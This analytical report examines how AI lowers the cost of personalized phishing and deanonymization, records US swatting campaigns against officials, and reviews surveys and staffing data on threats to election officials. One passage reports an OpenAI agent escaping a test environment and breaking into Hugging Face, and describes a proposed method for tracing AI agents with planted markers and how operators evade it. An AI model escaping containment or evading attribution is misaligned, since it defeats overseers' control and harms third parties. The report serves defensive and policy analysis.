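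*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-written and human-written phishing emails during anti-phishing training for 7,741 employees of a German university. AI wrote personalized emails to 3,310 of them using what it found on the web. A senior researcher wrote to another 100, spending five minutes on research and two on writing for each. Everyone else received a generic email.

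The table adds an earlier experiment with GPT-4, *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), in which the AI emails were not personalized.

| Experiment | Participants | Clicked on AI's email | Clicked on a human expert's email | Clicked on an ordinary or generic email | Cost per AI email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Devising and Detecting Phishing* | 112 | 30–44% | 69–79% | 19–28% | – |
| Heiding and colleagues | 101 | 54% | 54% | 12% | 4 cents |
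| Czybik and colleagues | 7,741 | 10% | 24% | 4% | 3 cents |

The rates can only be compared within a row because the studies had different kinds of recipients. Heiding's volunteers had signed up to receive emails, while the university had sent its employees training material and told them to delete anything suspicious. Czybik and colleagues used fairly small models that they could run themselves, and ChatGPT produced better profiles in a small trial. A determined attacker with the best models of late 2026 would probably do better than 10%.

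However, the jump from 4% to 10% overstates the benefit of personalization. The personalized emails went only to employees with some public information online, while most of the generic ones went to employees with none. Among employees with public information, between 3.3% and 7.6% clicked on generic emails, depending on the subgroup. These subgroups had only about 100 people each, but their results suggest that personalization roughly doubled the click rate.

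About 6% of the people with the most public information about them clicked on the AI's personalized email, compared with more than 12% of the others. Czybik and colleagues found that when the models had a lot of material, they paraphrased it and strayed from the specific details that make a message convincing. Better models may not have this weakness. But key individuals often have long public records, so the average click rate may overstate how often they would click.

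In this experiment, AI offered very little to an attacker targeting one person. It saved seven minutes of work but was less than half as likely to succeed as the researcher. Its advantage was that it could write thousands of emails at the same price.

In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants rated AI emails based on public social media posts as more realistic and less suspicious than real phishing emails. The AI emails rated most suspicious mostly tried to frighten the reader, flirt or offer something in exchange. These ratings don't measure clicks, but they suggest that AI is better at passing for a normal correspondent than at manipulating people with fear.

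### Identifying anonymous writers

Language models can also work out who wrote something. Staab and colleagues had earlier found that models can infer personal attributes from people's online posts. The models mostly used clues that a skilled investigator would also notice, and their advantage was their low cost.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether an AI agent could identify people from such clues. They took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, and removed the links and other direct identifiers. The agent then searched the web and correctly named 226 of them, or 67%. It named the wrong person 25 times and otherwise gave no answer. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, or roughly $1.50 to $6 per correct name. Lermen and colleagues estimate that a human investigator could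 need hours for each person.

They also compared AI with older software at matching Hacker News accounts to LinkedIn profiles. With both methods tuned so that 99% of their answers were right, AI matched 45% of the accounts and the older method 0.1%. Matching Reddit users across different film forums was much harder, and AI matched only 2.8% of them.

The Hacker News users were easier to identify than most anonymous writers because they had never tried to hide who they were. In a more realistic test, the agent tried to identify 33 scientists from interviews published without their names. It identified nine correctly, as far as the researchers could tell by checking each answer themselves.

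This ability adds little to an attack on a judge or an election director, whose name is already public. It is more dangerous for whistleblowers and others who depend on anonymity. It could also help someone discredit an official by finding the official's pseudonymous posts. Even at 90% accuracy, one accusation in ten would target the wrong person, who would probably receive the same abuse.

### Which steps become cheaper

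Research and writing have become very cheap. Copying a voice is also easier, and criminals have used cloned voices in fraud and hoax emergency calls. The evidence on persistence comes mainly from attacks on computer systems. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI agents. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agents worked faster than people, searched exhaustively, learned from their failures and cost little to run. But the NCSC said that none of the weaknesses the agents exploited were new, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks it had seen.

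Persistence may help an AI agent less with phishing than with hacking. An agent can keep probing a network until it finds a weakness, but a person who receives a hundred strange messages is likely to grow suspicious or call the police. With harassment, however, the repetition is part of the harm.

AI helps much less with getting an institution to act on the attack. The phishing experiments ended when the target clicked a link, which doesn't by itself move money or change a ruling. To estimate how often a click leads to a payoff, Heiding and colleagues had to borrow figures from ordinary online marketing, which ranged from 0.6% to 7.9%. If a finance office requires a second signature, the attacker has to deceive two people, however little it cost to write the first email with AI.

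Using AI to write messages also doesn't protect an attacker from arrest. Police can still trace payments, accounts and network records, and every extra message gives them more evidence.

It is hard to tell how much AI has increased actual harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists fraud, blackmail and deliberate damage to people's reputations among the criminal uses of AI-made content. It finds that reported incidents are rising, but that there is too little systematic data on their frequency and severity to show how much AI adds to the overall risk.

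### What a tenfold fall in cost would change

Suppose an attempt to steal an official's password costs $10 and works 2% of the time, and AI cuts the cost to $1 without changing the success rate. The effect depends on what had been limiting the attacker.

| What limits the attacker | Attempts before | Attempts after | Expected successes before | Expected successes after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A budget of $1,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 2 | 20 |
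| A grudge against ten officials, with one attempt on each | 10 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Fear of arrest, with a 1% risk per attempt and a limit of about 10% overall | 10 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The attacker with a fixed budget does ten times as much damage, while the other two only save $90. A tool that cut the risk of arrest to 0.1% per attempt would help the frightened attacker far more, because he could then make about 100 attempts at the same overall risk.

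Fraudsters mostly resemble the first attacker, and so do some states. The Chinese campaign that OpenAI described employed hundreds of people, who had little reason to fear arrest at home, so cheaper labour could expand it considerably. Someone furious with a particular judge is more like the second attacker.

However, the motive needed for an attack depends partly on how much effort the attack takes. A person with a mild grudge who wouldn't spend an evening composing threats might spend a minute asking an AI to do it. In its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC judged that AI was unlikely to change what hostile actors want. That judgment doesn't establish how many people already wanted to attack someone but never bothered.

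Success rates may also fall as volume rises, since people who receive more fake messages have more reason to distrust them.

### Reaching hundreds of officials at once

The best argument that cheap attacks could destabilize institutions is that, although losing one election clerk rarely matters, AI might let one attacker reach the clerks in every county at the same time. Czybik and colleagues describe how a researcher named Hazell used AI to write phishing emails to more than 600 members of the UK Parliament for a few cents each, but never sent them.

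Czybik's figures give a rough idea of the scale. Imagine an attacker who writes to ten people in each of 500 local election offices. At three cents each, the 5,000 emails would cost $150. Writing them by hand at seven minutes each would take one person about 15 working weeks. If 10% of recipients clicked, independently of each other, about 65% of the offices would have at least one person who did:

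1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

That is about 325 offices. Heiding's middle estimate is that 2.35% of clicks lead to a payoff, so the 500 clicks would produce about 12 successes. Most would probably be stolen passwords rather than offices that couldn't hold an election.

Even 12 losses could be serious if they came on the same morning, because neighbouring offices might be unable to lend each other staff. Harassment could also affect more people than phishing does, since a threat can frighten someone who never clicks on anything. An attacker who sends 5,000 personalized threats could leave many posts empty even if only a small share of the recipients resigned. Tests of AI tools can't show whether they would resign, because that depends on how people react to threats.

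Attacking many targets also makes detection more likely. Czybik and colleagues found that their own emails shared patterns, such as the sender names, that a filter could have caught once someone had spotted them. The NCSC called the AI-driven attacks on computer systems noisy and therefore easy to detect, although it warned that future tools might be quieter. A campaign against 500 offices also gives those offices a reason to warn each other.

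### What defenders gain

AI can both write and detect phishing emails. Heiding and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, examine 363 phishing emails and 18 legitimate ones. It flagged 97% of the phishing emails and none of the legitimate ones. However, 18 emails are far too few to measure the false alarm rate, which could be as high as 15%. At that rate, staff would soon start to ignore the warnings.

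The protection institutions actually have may be much worse. When Czybik and colleagues ran 3,949 of their emails through the university's commercial filter, it flagged one. They recommend limiting the damage a click can do, for example by requiring a second proof of identity at login and giving each account access only to what its owner needs. These measures work equally well whether a person or an AI wrote the email. David Chismon of the NCSC still expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defensive systems aren't yet reliable enough.

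Tracing an attack to its source is harder when an AI agent carries it out. The victim sees the agent's messages, while the company that hosts the model sees which account is using it, and neither can easily connect the two. In 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Who Owns This Agent?*, Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, but the source became clear only when its investigation connected with OpenAI's.

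The same paper proposes a way to close this gap. The police or another authorized body would place distinctive content where the agent will read it, and the model's host would search its logs for that content to find the account running the agent. Simple markers worked almost perfectly when the operator wasn't trying to hide, but an operator can remove them by rewriting incoming text. The researchers therefore also used markers based on meaning, such as a particular combination of topic and tone. These survived the researchers' attempts at evasion, and removing them also removes information the agent needs for its task.

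This method could increase the risk of arrest, which still limits attackers who use cheap AI. But it works only if the agent reads what the authorities plant and the model's host cooperates. It doesn't work against models that attackers run on their own computers, as Czybik and colleagues ran theirs. An account may also lead investigators to the wrong person, since the NCSC has seen attackers buy access from illegal resellers.

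Ordinary investigation can still identify attackers by combining platform records, payments and court orders. But according to *Who Owns This Agent?*, each case takes so much work that investigators couldn't keep up with a large increase in cases. That is a bigger problem if thousands of people each harass one official than if one person harasses thousands of officials, because a single successful investigation could end the lone harasser's campaign.

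## Records of swatting and doxxing campaigns

Since 2020, hoax callers have sent police to the homes of dozens of US lawmakers, judges and election officials. Court records and news reports show what happened to some of these people, and sometimes whether their institutions kept working. The calls terrified families, led to injuries and took police away from real emergencies. There is much less evidence that the calls stopped a legislature or a court from doing its job.

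### The winter of 2023–24

The best-documented campaign came from an online group that Thomasz Szabo, a Romanian, founded and led. The Justice Department's *Romanian Citizen Pleads Guilty to ‘Swatting’ Numerous Members of Congress* describes a spree from December 24, 2023 into early January. The victims included at least 25 members of Congress or their relatives, 27 current or former state officials or their relatives, 13 senior federal law enforcement officials, six other senior federal officials and several federal judges. One member of the group boasted to Szabo of more than 25 swattings in a day.

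The conspiracy had started by December 2020. The Justice Department's *Two Foreign Nationals Charged in Swatting Conspiracy Targeting Lawmakers* lists 61 officials and 40 private individuals among the swatting victims, as well as bomb threats against four businesses, four religious institutions and a university. Szabo pleaded guilty in June 2025, and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison on April 29, 2026 (Kunzelman, 2026, *Romanian man sentenced to prison for swatting spree*). The case against his co-defendant, Nemanja Radovanovic of Serbia, was still unresolved then.

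Several of the victims were state politicians in Georgia. WABE's *2 men from Europe charged with ‘swatting’ plot targeting former US president* describes how a police tactical team, fire trucks and an ambulance came to state senator Clint Dixon's home on Christmas Day and again the next day. Another state senator, Kim Jackson, said she stopped looking over her shoulder only when the Secret Service identified the suspects, about eight months after the call. The indictment alleges that one hoax led to a car crash that injured people.

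Prosecutors said the spree diverted police, but they described no resignations, cancelled votes or postponed hearings. This omission is weak evidence that none occurred, since prosecutors could convict Szabo without looking for them. The spree was also a fairly easy test for Congress, which was in recess for most of it.

During the same weeks, a caller reported a shooting at the home of Tanya Chutkan, the federal judge in Donald Trump's election case, and another hoax targeted the prosecutor, Jack Smith. Chutkan was still overseeing the case the following August. According to The Star's *US ‘swatting’ pranks stoke alarm in election year*, after someone swatted the home of Senator Rick Scott of Florida, he helped introduce a bill with prison terms of up to 20 years.

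Szabo's group doesn't seem to have wanted any particular decision from its victims. He told Radovanovic to pick targets from both parties because "we are not on any side", and prosecutors said the group valued the attacks as entertainment. Someone who wanted to influence a court might have swatted the same few judges every week during a trial, which would be much harder to endure than a single night's attack. The spree shows that a handful of people can reach dozens of officials in a fortnight, but it is weak evidence of what they could achieve if they were trying to influence decisions.

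### One teenager's 375 calls

Alan Filion, a Californian who was a minor at the time, made more than 375 swatting and threat calls between August 2022 and January 2024. Kunzelman reports that Filion carried out the winter spree with Radovanovic, so the totals for the two campaigns overlap. Most types of target listed in the Justice Department's *California Teenager Sentenced to 48 Months in Prison for Nationwide Swatting Spree* are places, such as schools, universities and religious institutions, rather than officials. Filion also ran swatting as a business and advertised his prices online.

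In some cases, police entered a home with their weapons drawn and detained the people inside. In one call to a police dispatcher in Texas, Filion gave the name and address of a senior federal law enforcement officer, claimed to have killed the officer's mother and threatened to shoot any police who came.

The worst outcomes have not depended on the victim's importance. *Villanova University was targeted by ‘swatting.’* (Tuquero, 2025) recounts the death of a 60-year-old Tennessee man in 2020. People who wanted his Twitter username falsely reported a murder, and he had a heart attack after police arrived with guns drawn.

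A few people can make so many calls that arresting them can have a large effect. The Riedman Report's *What is swatting and is it getting worse?*, by the creator of a database of school shootings, says that hoaxes at schools mostly faded after police caught several serial callers. The Educator's School Safety Network, a non-profit, counted 446 school swattings in 2022–23 and 158 the following year, and partly attributed the fall to increased prosecution. The effect didn't last everywhere, since universities suffered a new wave in August 2025.

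### A legislature under threat

In late 2025, President Trump wanted Indiana's state Senate, where Republicans held 40 of the 50 seats, to redraw the state's congressional districts to help their party. In mid-November, Senate leaders said they would not hold a vote because the plan lacked support, and Trump attacked them on social media. *Republican lawmakers in Indiana face 'a very dangerous and intimidating process'* (Beaumont and Volmert, 2025) reports that threats began shortly afterwards and reached about a dozen Republican senators.

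PBS reported that a hoax brought deputies to Senator Greg Goode's home the same day Trump criticized him by name, and that nobody was hurt. Senator Jean Leising faced a pipe bomb scare, and Senator Linda Rogers received threats at her home and at her family's golf course. By late November, authorities had confirmed that five senators were victims of swatting, according to InkFreeNews' *FBI Joins Indiana State Police In Lawmaker Swatting Investigation* (2025).

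The Senate met anyway and rejected the plan 31 to 19 (CBS News, *Indiana GOP redistricting bill fails in state Senate despite pressure from Trump*). Several of the 21 Republicans who voted no told the Associated Press that they had leaned against the plan from the start because their constituents disliked it (AP interviews carried by Fortune, 2025). Others objected to Trump's tone. Senator Sue Glick thought the pressure and threats from Washington had backfired (InkFreeNews, *Senate Republicans Reject Trump’s Plea For Gerrymandered Maps*, 2025).

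If the threats were meant to get the plan passed, they failed. But their purpose is uncertain, and Senator Andy Zay, who supported the plan but had criticized how the White House was pushing it, also faced a bomb scare. The senators were under ordinary political pressure too, including promises to fund challengers against them, so nobody can cleanly separate the effect of the threats from the effect of that pressure. The Senate held a vote that its leaders had ruled out a month earlier. Months of White House lobbying explain that better than the hoax calls do, but the calls may have contributed. Fear may also have influenced some of the 19 senators who voted yes, and they would have had little reason to say so.

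The size of the majority also protected the Senate, because at least six opponents would have had to switch sides for the plan to pass. If the chamber had been split by one vote, frightening a single senator could have changed the result.

### From homes to public buildings

The university hoaxes of August 2025 did not appear to target any key individual. The Riedman Report lists nine universities that received false reports of shootings as the academic year began. At Villanova, in Pennsylvania, an alert about a gunman interrupted a mass for new students on August 21. Police arrived within minutes and found no gunman.

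Similar hoaxes continued into 2026. The *Public Safety Threat Report* (2026) from the Public Safety Threat Alliance, an information-sharing group for the emergency services, describes evacuations at several university campuses early in the year and hoax calls that closed zoos in the spring.

| Campaign | Period | Targets | Harm to people | Visible effect on institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szabo's group | December 2020 – January 2024 | 61 officials and 40 private individuals in the indictment | Emergency teams at family homes, a crash with injuries | Diverted police; prosecutors mention no resignation or halted vote |
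| Alan Filion | August 2022 – January 2024 | More than 375 calls, many to schools and religious institutions | Police detained people at gunpoint | Police and dispatchers unavailable for other emergencies |
| Universities | August 2025 | At least nine | Students and staff feared for their lives | Lockdowns, an interrupted service |
| Indiana senators | November – December 2025 | About a dozen | Frightened families, bomb scares | The vote went ahead and the plan failed |
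| Campuses and zoos | Early 2026 | Several of each | Evacuations | Temporary closures |

Most of these interruptions were probably short. When a hoax put Blair High School in Pasadena into lockdown in September 2025, one student learned after 20 to 30 minutes that there was no gunman (Ozebek, 2026, *SoCal police see surge in swatting calls targeting schools, celebrities, hospitals*). A bomb threat can take longer to resolve because police may search a building for hours.

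In a notice published on August 4, 2026, the FBI reported that swatters, who had traditionally targeted private individuals they disliked, were shifting towards schools, government buildings, religious institutions, public transport and hospitals. Their aim was to disrupt operations or cause general fear. The FBI described the recent incidents as part of a larger coordinated effort to hit many places at once.

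Swatters disrupt hospitals by reporting a bomb in the building, which fits poorly with a theory built on key individuals. If a hospital depended on a few irreplaceable people, an attacker who wanted to disrupt it would have good reason to find out who they were. A bomb threat doesn't require knowing who does what, because it interrupts everyone's work, however easy they are to replace. Harassing the hospital's director at home would probably disrupt fewer patients' treatment.

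The shift gives more support to the concern about correlated loss, because an evacuation removes everyone at once. They can return once the police have finished, so the greatest danger is to work that can't wait a few hours, such as counting votes. The Public Safety Threat Alliance mentions reports from 2025 of automated bomb threats against offices that count votes. A legal power to extend the deadline would give an election some protection.

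The notice gives no figures, so the size of the shift is unclear. Hoaxes against schools were already widespread in early 2023. Private homes were still the most frequent target in 2025, according to the Public Safety Threat Alliance. Attacks on buildings may have increased without a drop in attacks on individuals.

Swatting most reliably disrupts the police force that has to answer the call. Prosecutors in Szabo's case said the swatting left fewer officers available for real emergencies. The Riedman Report estimates that police responses to school hoaxes in 2023 cost roughly $82 million or more, and describes officers accidentally firing their guns inside occupied schools in Massachusetts and Colorado. On the four-level scale used for the election office, this disruption counts as slower work rather than a lost function, though a ten-minute delay can be fatal to someone waiting for help.

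### AI-made voices in emergency calls

Some hoax callers now use artificial voices, but it is hard to tell how many. The best available number comes from a survey that the Public Safety Threat Alliance ran with APCO International, an association for emergency communications workers, between December 2025 and January 2026. Of 766 respondents, 641 had dealt with at least one swatting incident in the previous year. The survey recorded 262 reports of voices that seemed to be AI-generated.

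Dispatchers identified these voices by ear, from a robotic tone, flat rhythm or odd phrasing, but a nervous teenager reading from a script can sound the same. The FBI's notice lists seeming to read from a script and staying strangely calm as signs of a hoax, but doesn't attribute either to AI. The opposite error is just as likely, since a dispatcher wouldn't notice a convincing artificial voice. The true number could therefore be well above or below 262.

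The Public Safety Threat Alliance calls artificial audio a major and dangerous shift, but it ran its survey only once and acknowledges in its methods section that the results can't measure change over time. Artificial voices are also not entirely new. Vice reviewed recordings from an earlier campaign of dozens, possibly hundreds, of hoax threats and found that the caller's voice sounded computer-generated, but it couldn't tell whether the caller had used AI or another speech program.

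An artificial voice in these calls mostly hides who is speaking. That could lower the risk of arrest, though callers leave other traces too. AI could also let one person make many convincing calls at once, which would strain dispatchers more than the same calls spread over a year. Szabo's associate already claimed more than 25 swattings in a day, so a large number of calls would not by itself be a new problem.

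### Hiding addresses and warning the police

Attackers need people's addresses to swat them at home. Szabo's group collected home addresses before it made its calls, and Radovanovic told the Secret Service that a juvenile had supplied the addresses. An address alone can also be enough to intimidate someone. In 2025, judges in several US states received pizzas at home that they hadn't ordered, a sign that a stranger knew where they lived.

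Some of the pizza orders were placed in the name of Daniel Anderl, the son of federal judge Esther Salas. In July 2020, a lawyer with a grievance against Salas came to the family's home in New Jersey, shot Anderl dead and wounded his father. Using Anderl's name therefore made the deliveries death threats. Salas later returned to the bench and campaigned for better protection of judges' addresses.

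New Jersey passed Daniel's Law in 2020, and Congress passed a similar law for federal judges in 2022. Both let judges have their home addresses removed from websites and from the files of companies that sell personal data. This makes the addresses harder for an attacker to find, but it doesn't remove copies that people have already saved.

It is difficult to tell how well these laws work. Szabo's group targeted several federal judges in the winter of 2023–24, a year after Congress acted, so the federal law didn't end the danger. But it may have stopped attackers who gave up after a quick search and so would not appear in any court record. A fall in attacks wouldn't settle the question either, because arrests could also explain it.

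Police can reduce the harm from swatting even when an attacker has the right address. Officers in West Lafayette, Indiana, already knew that Senator Spencer Deery was a likely target when someone reported a false emergency at his home, so they didn't rush to the scene. His son and other children were waiting there for the school bus, and Deery said armed teams could otherwise have driven in among them. Making sure officers know who the likely targets are takes little effort, and it works the same way whether the caller's voice is human or artificial.

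Checking reports before responding is harder for schools and other public places. The Riedman Report argues that police should scale back their response when only one caller reports a shooting, because real shootings produce many calls. Daniel Flannery, a violence prevention researcher whom Tuquero interviewed, thinks it isn't feasible to check every report first, since most deaths in a real attack happen within three to eight minutes. The Los Angeles police train dispatchers to recognize hoaxes but always send at least some officers.

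### Incidents that nobody counts

The United States has no reliable national count of swatting. The FBI tracked about 600 incidents in 2023 and opened a national reporting database that year, but Tuquero notes that its data are not publicly available. In the dispatchers' survey, 473 respondents had handled between one and five incidents in a year, 100 had handled between six and ten, and 68 had handled more than ten. Taking the lowest number in each range gives a minimum of

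473 × 1 + 100 × 6 + 68 × 11 = 1,821

The survey's count is three times the FBI's figure, although many emergency centres didn't answer and another 60 respondents couldn't say how many incidents they had handled. The comparison is rough, because the years differ and more than one respondent may have reported the same incident.

Swatting counts vary partly because agencies file the same event under different names, such as a false alarm or misuse of an emergency line. Counts for schools vary even more. For the 2023–24 school year, the Public Safety Threat Alliance reports more than 850 swatting calls, while the Educator's School Safety Network found 158 by compiling media reports. Some of that gap may come from a misread date, since Tuquero gives an almost identical figure, 853, for the 18 months from January 2023 to June 2024.

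Nobody can use numbers like these to work out how often swatting damages an institution. The known cases also over-represent famous victims, dramatic police responses and callers careless enough to get caught. A senator's decision to stay in office makes the news, but an election clerk who leaves after a hoax call may tell only a supervisor.

Crime records are even less useful for detecting coercion. If a judge granted a delay because of a pizza delivery meant to intimidate her, the court file would show an ordinary legal reason for the delay.

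## Threats, resignations and changed decisions: surveys and staffing data

Crime records show who received threats but rarely how the threats affected their work. To find that out, researchers have surveyed officials and counted how many leave their jobs. They have studied American election officials most closely, because false claims of fraud after the 2020 presidential election exposed thousands of little-known clerks to years of abuse.

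### What election officials report

The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, surveys local election officials every year. In 2023, nearly one in three said they had experienced threats, harassment or abuse because of their job. The share was 36% in the 2024 survey, 38% in the *Local Election Officials Survey 2025* and 32% in the *Local Election Officials Survey 2026*.

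The fall from 38% to 32% doesn't necessarily mean the job became safer. The 2024 survey asked whether officials had ever had these experiences. If the later surveys kept that wording, nobody could move from yes to no, so the share could fall only if different people answered. Some officials with bad experiences may have left the job.

The low response rate is a bigger problem. In 2026 the Brennan Center invited 8,760 officials and 834 replied (just under 10%). The stated margin of error of 3 percentage points covers chance variation in who replies, but not the possibility that harassed officials are more likely to reply than others. If harassed officials were twice as likely to reply, the true share would be about 19% rather than 32%. If they were half as likely, perhaps because they distrust unexpected emails, it would be about 48%.

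Other surveys give quite different numbers. In 2024, 14% of the Brennan Center's respondents said someone had threatened them. But electionlineWeekly's *From Scarcity to Safety* describes a survey from the same year, by the Elections & Voting Information Center (EVIC) in Oregon, in which 30% reported direct threats. Abuse is clearly common, but these surveys don't establish exactly how common. They also have no comparison group, so they can't show whether election officials get more threats than head teachers or tax inspectors.

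Most of the threats don't seem to depend on technology. The Brennan Center's *Survey Finds Election Officials Remain Concerned About Safety, Lack of Government Support* (2026) reports that 65% of the officials who had been threatened were threatened in person, usually at the office. AI makes threatening messages and calls easier to produce, but it can't make someone show up in person. Still, 63% of officials worried that AI would make their job harder or more dangerous.

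### How many of them leave

Staffing records, unlike surveys, don't depend on who chooses to respond. For the Bipartisan Policy Center study *Election Official Turnover Rates from 2000–2024*, Ferrer, Thompson and Orey (2024) identified the chief election official of 6,290 counties and towns at every national election since 2000. They counted turnover when a different official had run the election four years earlier.

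Turnover by this measure rose from 28% in 2004 to 34% in 2020 and 39% in 2022. States Newsroom's *Turnover among election officials reaches new high, report finds* (2025) gives an updated figure of 40.9% for 2024. Over the same two decades, the share of chief officials with at least six years in the job fell from 60% to 47%.

Much of this rise continued a trend that began long before 2020. Turnover had been increasing by about 1.6 points every four years, which alone would have brought it to about 35% in 2022. Actual turnover was 4 points higher, or one extra departure a year for every hundred offices.

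Excess turnover was larger in big jurisdictions, as one would expect if threats were responsible. Turnover in places with at least 100,000 voting-age residents averaged about 35% until 2020, then rose to 46%. In a 2022 EVIC survey, 67% of officials in jurisdictions with more than 250,000 residents reported abuse, compared with 20% in those with fewer than 25,000.

But when Ferrer and colleagues linked turnover to survey answers from individual jurisdictions, they found similar turnover rates whether officials reported more harassment or less. They don't consider this conclusive, because the survey wasn't designed to answer the question. It also reached only officials in office in 2023, so it missed those who had already left because of threats. Still, this is the most direct test available, and it doesn't support the view that harassment is a leading cause of turnover.

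People inside the profession often link departures to the hostile climate. CBS News' *Threats, turmoil prompt record turnover among U.S. elections officials* quotes Heider Garcia, who ran elections in Dallas County, Texas, as calling the link "undeniable". It also reports that 77 of the 254 election jurisdictions in Texas (30%) had lost at least one official since 2020, which is lower than the national rate. Garcia may well be right about the colleagues he knows, but ordinary turnover is so high that these departures are not evidence of anything unusual.

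### Saying one may leave, and leaving

Surveys of officials' intentions have caused more alarm than the staffing records justify. In 2022, about 20% of 596 officials told the Brennan Center that they meant to leave before the November 2024 election. At the 2020 turnover rate, between 19% and 27% would have left over the next two or three years anyway.

Some officials who plan to leave are simply reaching retirement age. About three-quarters of election officials in 2020 were 50 or older. Ferrer and colleagues found that 62% of those aged 65 or over had left by early 2024, compared with 36% of those between 50 and 65. Saying in a survey that one might quit is also easier than quitting, which may mean giving up a salary and part of a pension. The EVIC research found that safety worries made officials more likely to say they would leave, but it didn't measure whether they left.

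Low pay and frequent changes in election law also lead people to leave, according to Michigan Public (2024). There is only weak evidence that workload does the same. Ferrer's *The Effect of Workload on Public Official Retention* compared jurisdictions that held different numbers of elections and found no significant relationship between the number of election days and turnover. Ferrer suggests that pay and political pressure may matter more.

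Issue One's *Turning the Tide on Turnover* examined how officials left in 11 Western states between November 2020 and November 2025. About 76% of the departures were voluntary, and most of the rest came from term limits or lost elections. Officials who left voluntarily had very different reasons. One county recorder in Arizona said threats had contributed to her decision, while another official took a better job with the state of Nevada.

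About 80% of counties decided by 5 points or less in the 2020 presidential election lost an official, compared with 40% of those decided by more than 50 points. Accusations of fraud may have contributed to this difference, since most were directed at close counties. But close counties also tend to be larger, and larger counties had higher turnover even before 2020.

### How many posts are empty

These Western states have 430 chief election officials, and just over 250 people left the job in five years. That is about 50 a year, or a departure rate of 11.6%. Shasta County in California took about a month to replace an official who resigned in April 2025. If every county were that quick, the vacancy formula would give

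430 × 0.116 × 1/12 ≈ 4 vacancies

or about 1% of posts. Even if threats had caused every voluntary departure, they would account for only three of the four.

Cochise County, Arizona, took 13 months to find a permanent director after April 2024, and an interim director from the county's computing department covered the presidential election. If every post took that long to fill, about 48 of the 430 would lack a permanent holder at any time, after correcting for posts already empty. Hiring speed affects the number of vacancies far more than any plausible change in departures. Threats may also slow hiring, which turnover figures don't capture. More than half of the officials in the 2026 survey worried that intimidation would make it harder to keep or recruit staff.

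Officials tend to leave when it does least harm, rather than at the steady rate assumed in the formula. In nearly all of these states, departures peaked in the year after the 2022 midterms, which left successors many months to prepare for the next national election.

The formula also does not account for who gets the job. In Shasta County, a clerk who had served for nearly 20 years retired in May 2024 with heart failure, saying that she could not reduce her stress in the current environment. Her successor also resigned for health reasons. The county's board then appointed Clint Curtis, who, according to Issue One, had embraced fringe theories associated with people who deny election results. This outcome would have suited an attacker who wanted a sceptic in charge, but it depended on the board's choice. The vacancy would have mattered much less if the board had wanted another conventional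 clerk.

### Whether new officials ran elections worse

Ferrer and colleagues found no noticeable fall in voter turnout where the chief election official had changed. This result is preliminary, and turnout can hold steady even when a county makes errors such as printing the wrong ballots. The new officials had worked in elections for an average of more than eight years before taking over, and 11 years in large jurisdictions, so most places had a trained deputy or an experienced outsider available.

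Some offices made mistakes that inexperience may explain. In August 2024, 188 people in Douglas County, Wisconsin, voted on ballots with the wrong state Assembly race. The county clerk, Kaci Jo Lundgren, took full blame but told reporters that inexperienced election officials had almost certainly been a factor, according to Wisconsin Watch (2024), though she had an obvious reason to mention other causes.

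Mistakes can also come before the threats and departures. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Where Have All the Election Officials Gone?* reports that officials in Luzerne County, Pennsylvania, received threats after a series of administrative problems in November 2022. In Pinal County, Arizona, one election director lost the job days after a ballot-printing error. Four directors left in about two and a half years, and the county's November 2022 results contained errors. The county then gave the work to its elected recorder, who ran the 2024 election without major problems. A simple comparison would show that offices with high turnover make more errors, but not whether the errors or the departures came first.

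Losing a whole office at once is the most serious test of an institution. In August 2022, less than three months before a national election, the entire election staff of Gillespie County, Texas, resigned, and at least one of them cited threats. Other county officials took over, and the election went ahead. But the county is small, and the work would be much harder to cover if all the election staff resigned in a place like Phoenix.

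Voting went smoothly in the November 2026 midterms, which tested the whole system after several years of high turnover. Huseman (2026), in *After months of anxiety over Trump administration’s tactics, voting runs smoothly*, reports administrative mistakes in Milwaukee and in Leavenworth County, Kansas, and a programming error that disrupted counting in Westchester County, New York, where voters could still cast their ballots.

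A few polling places received threats. A bomb threat briefly forced voting outdoors in Ohio (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Election security center reports limited threats as voting glitches fuel fraud claims*), and another did the same at a high school in Gibraltar, Michigan (Scripps News, 2026, *Voting moved outside following bomb threat at Michigan polling location*). Neither threat targeted a key individual, and voting continued outdoors in both places.

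Election officials had also faced pressure from the federal government. Nissenbaum (2026), in *The Trump administration’s threats to prosecute election officials have stoked fear*, describes court filings in which officials said they feared prosecution for doing their jobs. Federal agents had visited election offices and pressed officials to set aside ballots. Unlike anonymous harassers, the people behind this intimidation had legal power. Courts blocked part of the federal effort before the vote.

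Election day reports can't show whether fear affected less visible decisions, such as whether an official challenged a dubious request for voter data. They also include little about what happens after the votes are counted. Fifield and Elkind (2026) found in *Voting Experts Feared “Chaos” on Election Day. So Far, It Hasn't Materialized* that election lawyers were more worried about challenges to the results than about the voting itself.

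### Health officials in the pandemic

Local health officials faced a similar wave of hostility when COVID-19 arrived in 2020, but many could make binding decisions alone. In much of the United States, one county health officer could close restaurants or require masks.

In *Pandemic-Related Workplace Violence and Its Impact on Public Health Officials* (2022), Ward, Stone and colleagues combined a national survey of local health departments with news reports from March 2020 to January 2021. They found 57% of responding departments had experienced harassment, with at least 1,499 separate experiences. They also identified 222 officials who had left their posts, 36% of them (about 80 people) alongside reports of harassment.

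The 57% is a share of departments, so it includes departments where only one employee received abuse. In a survey of more than 26,000 public health workers that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published in 2021, about 12% had received job-related threats.

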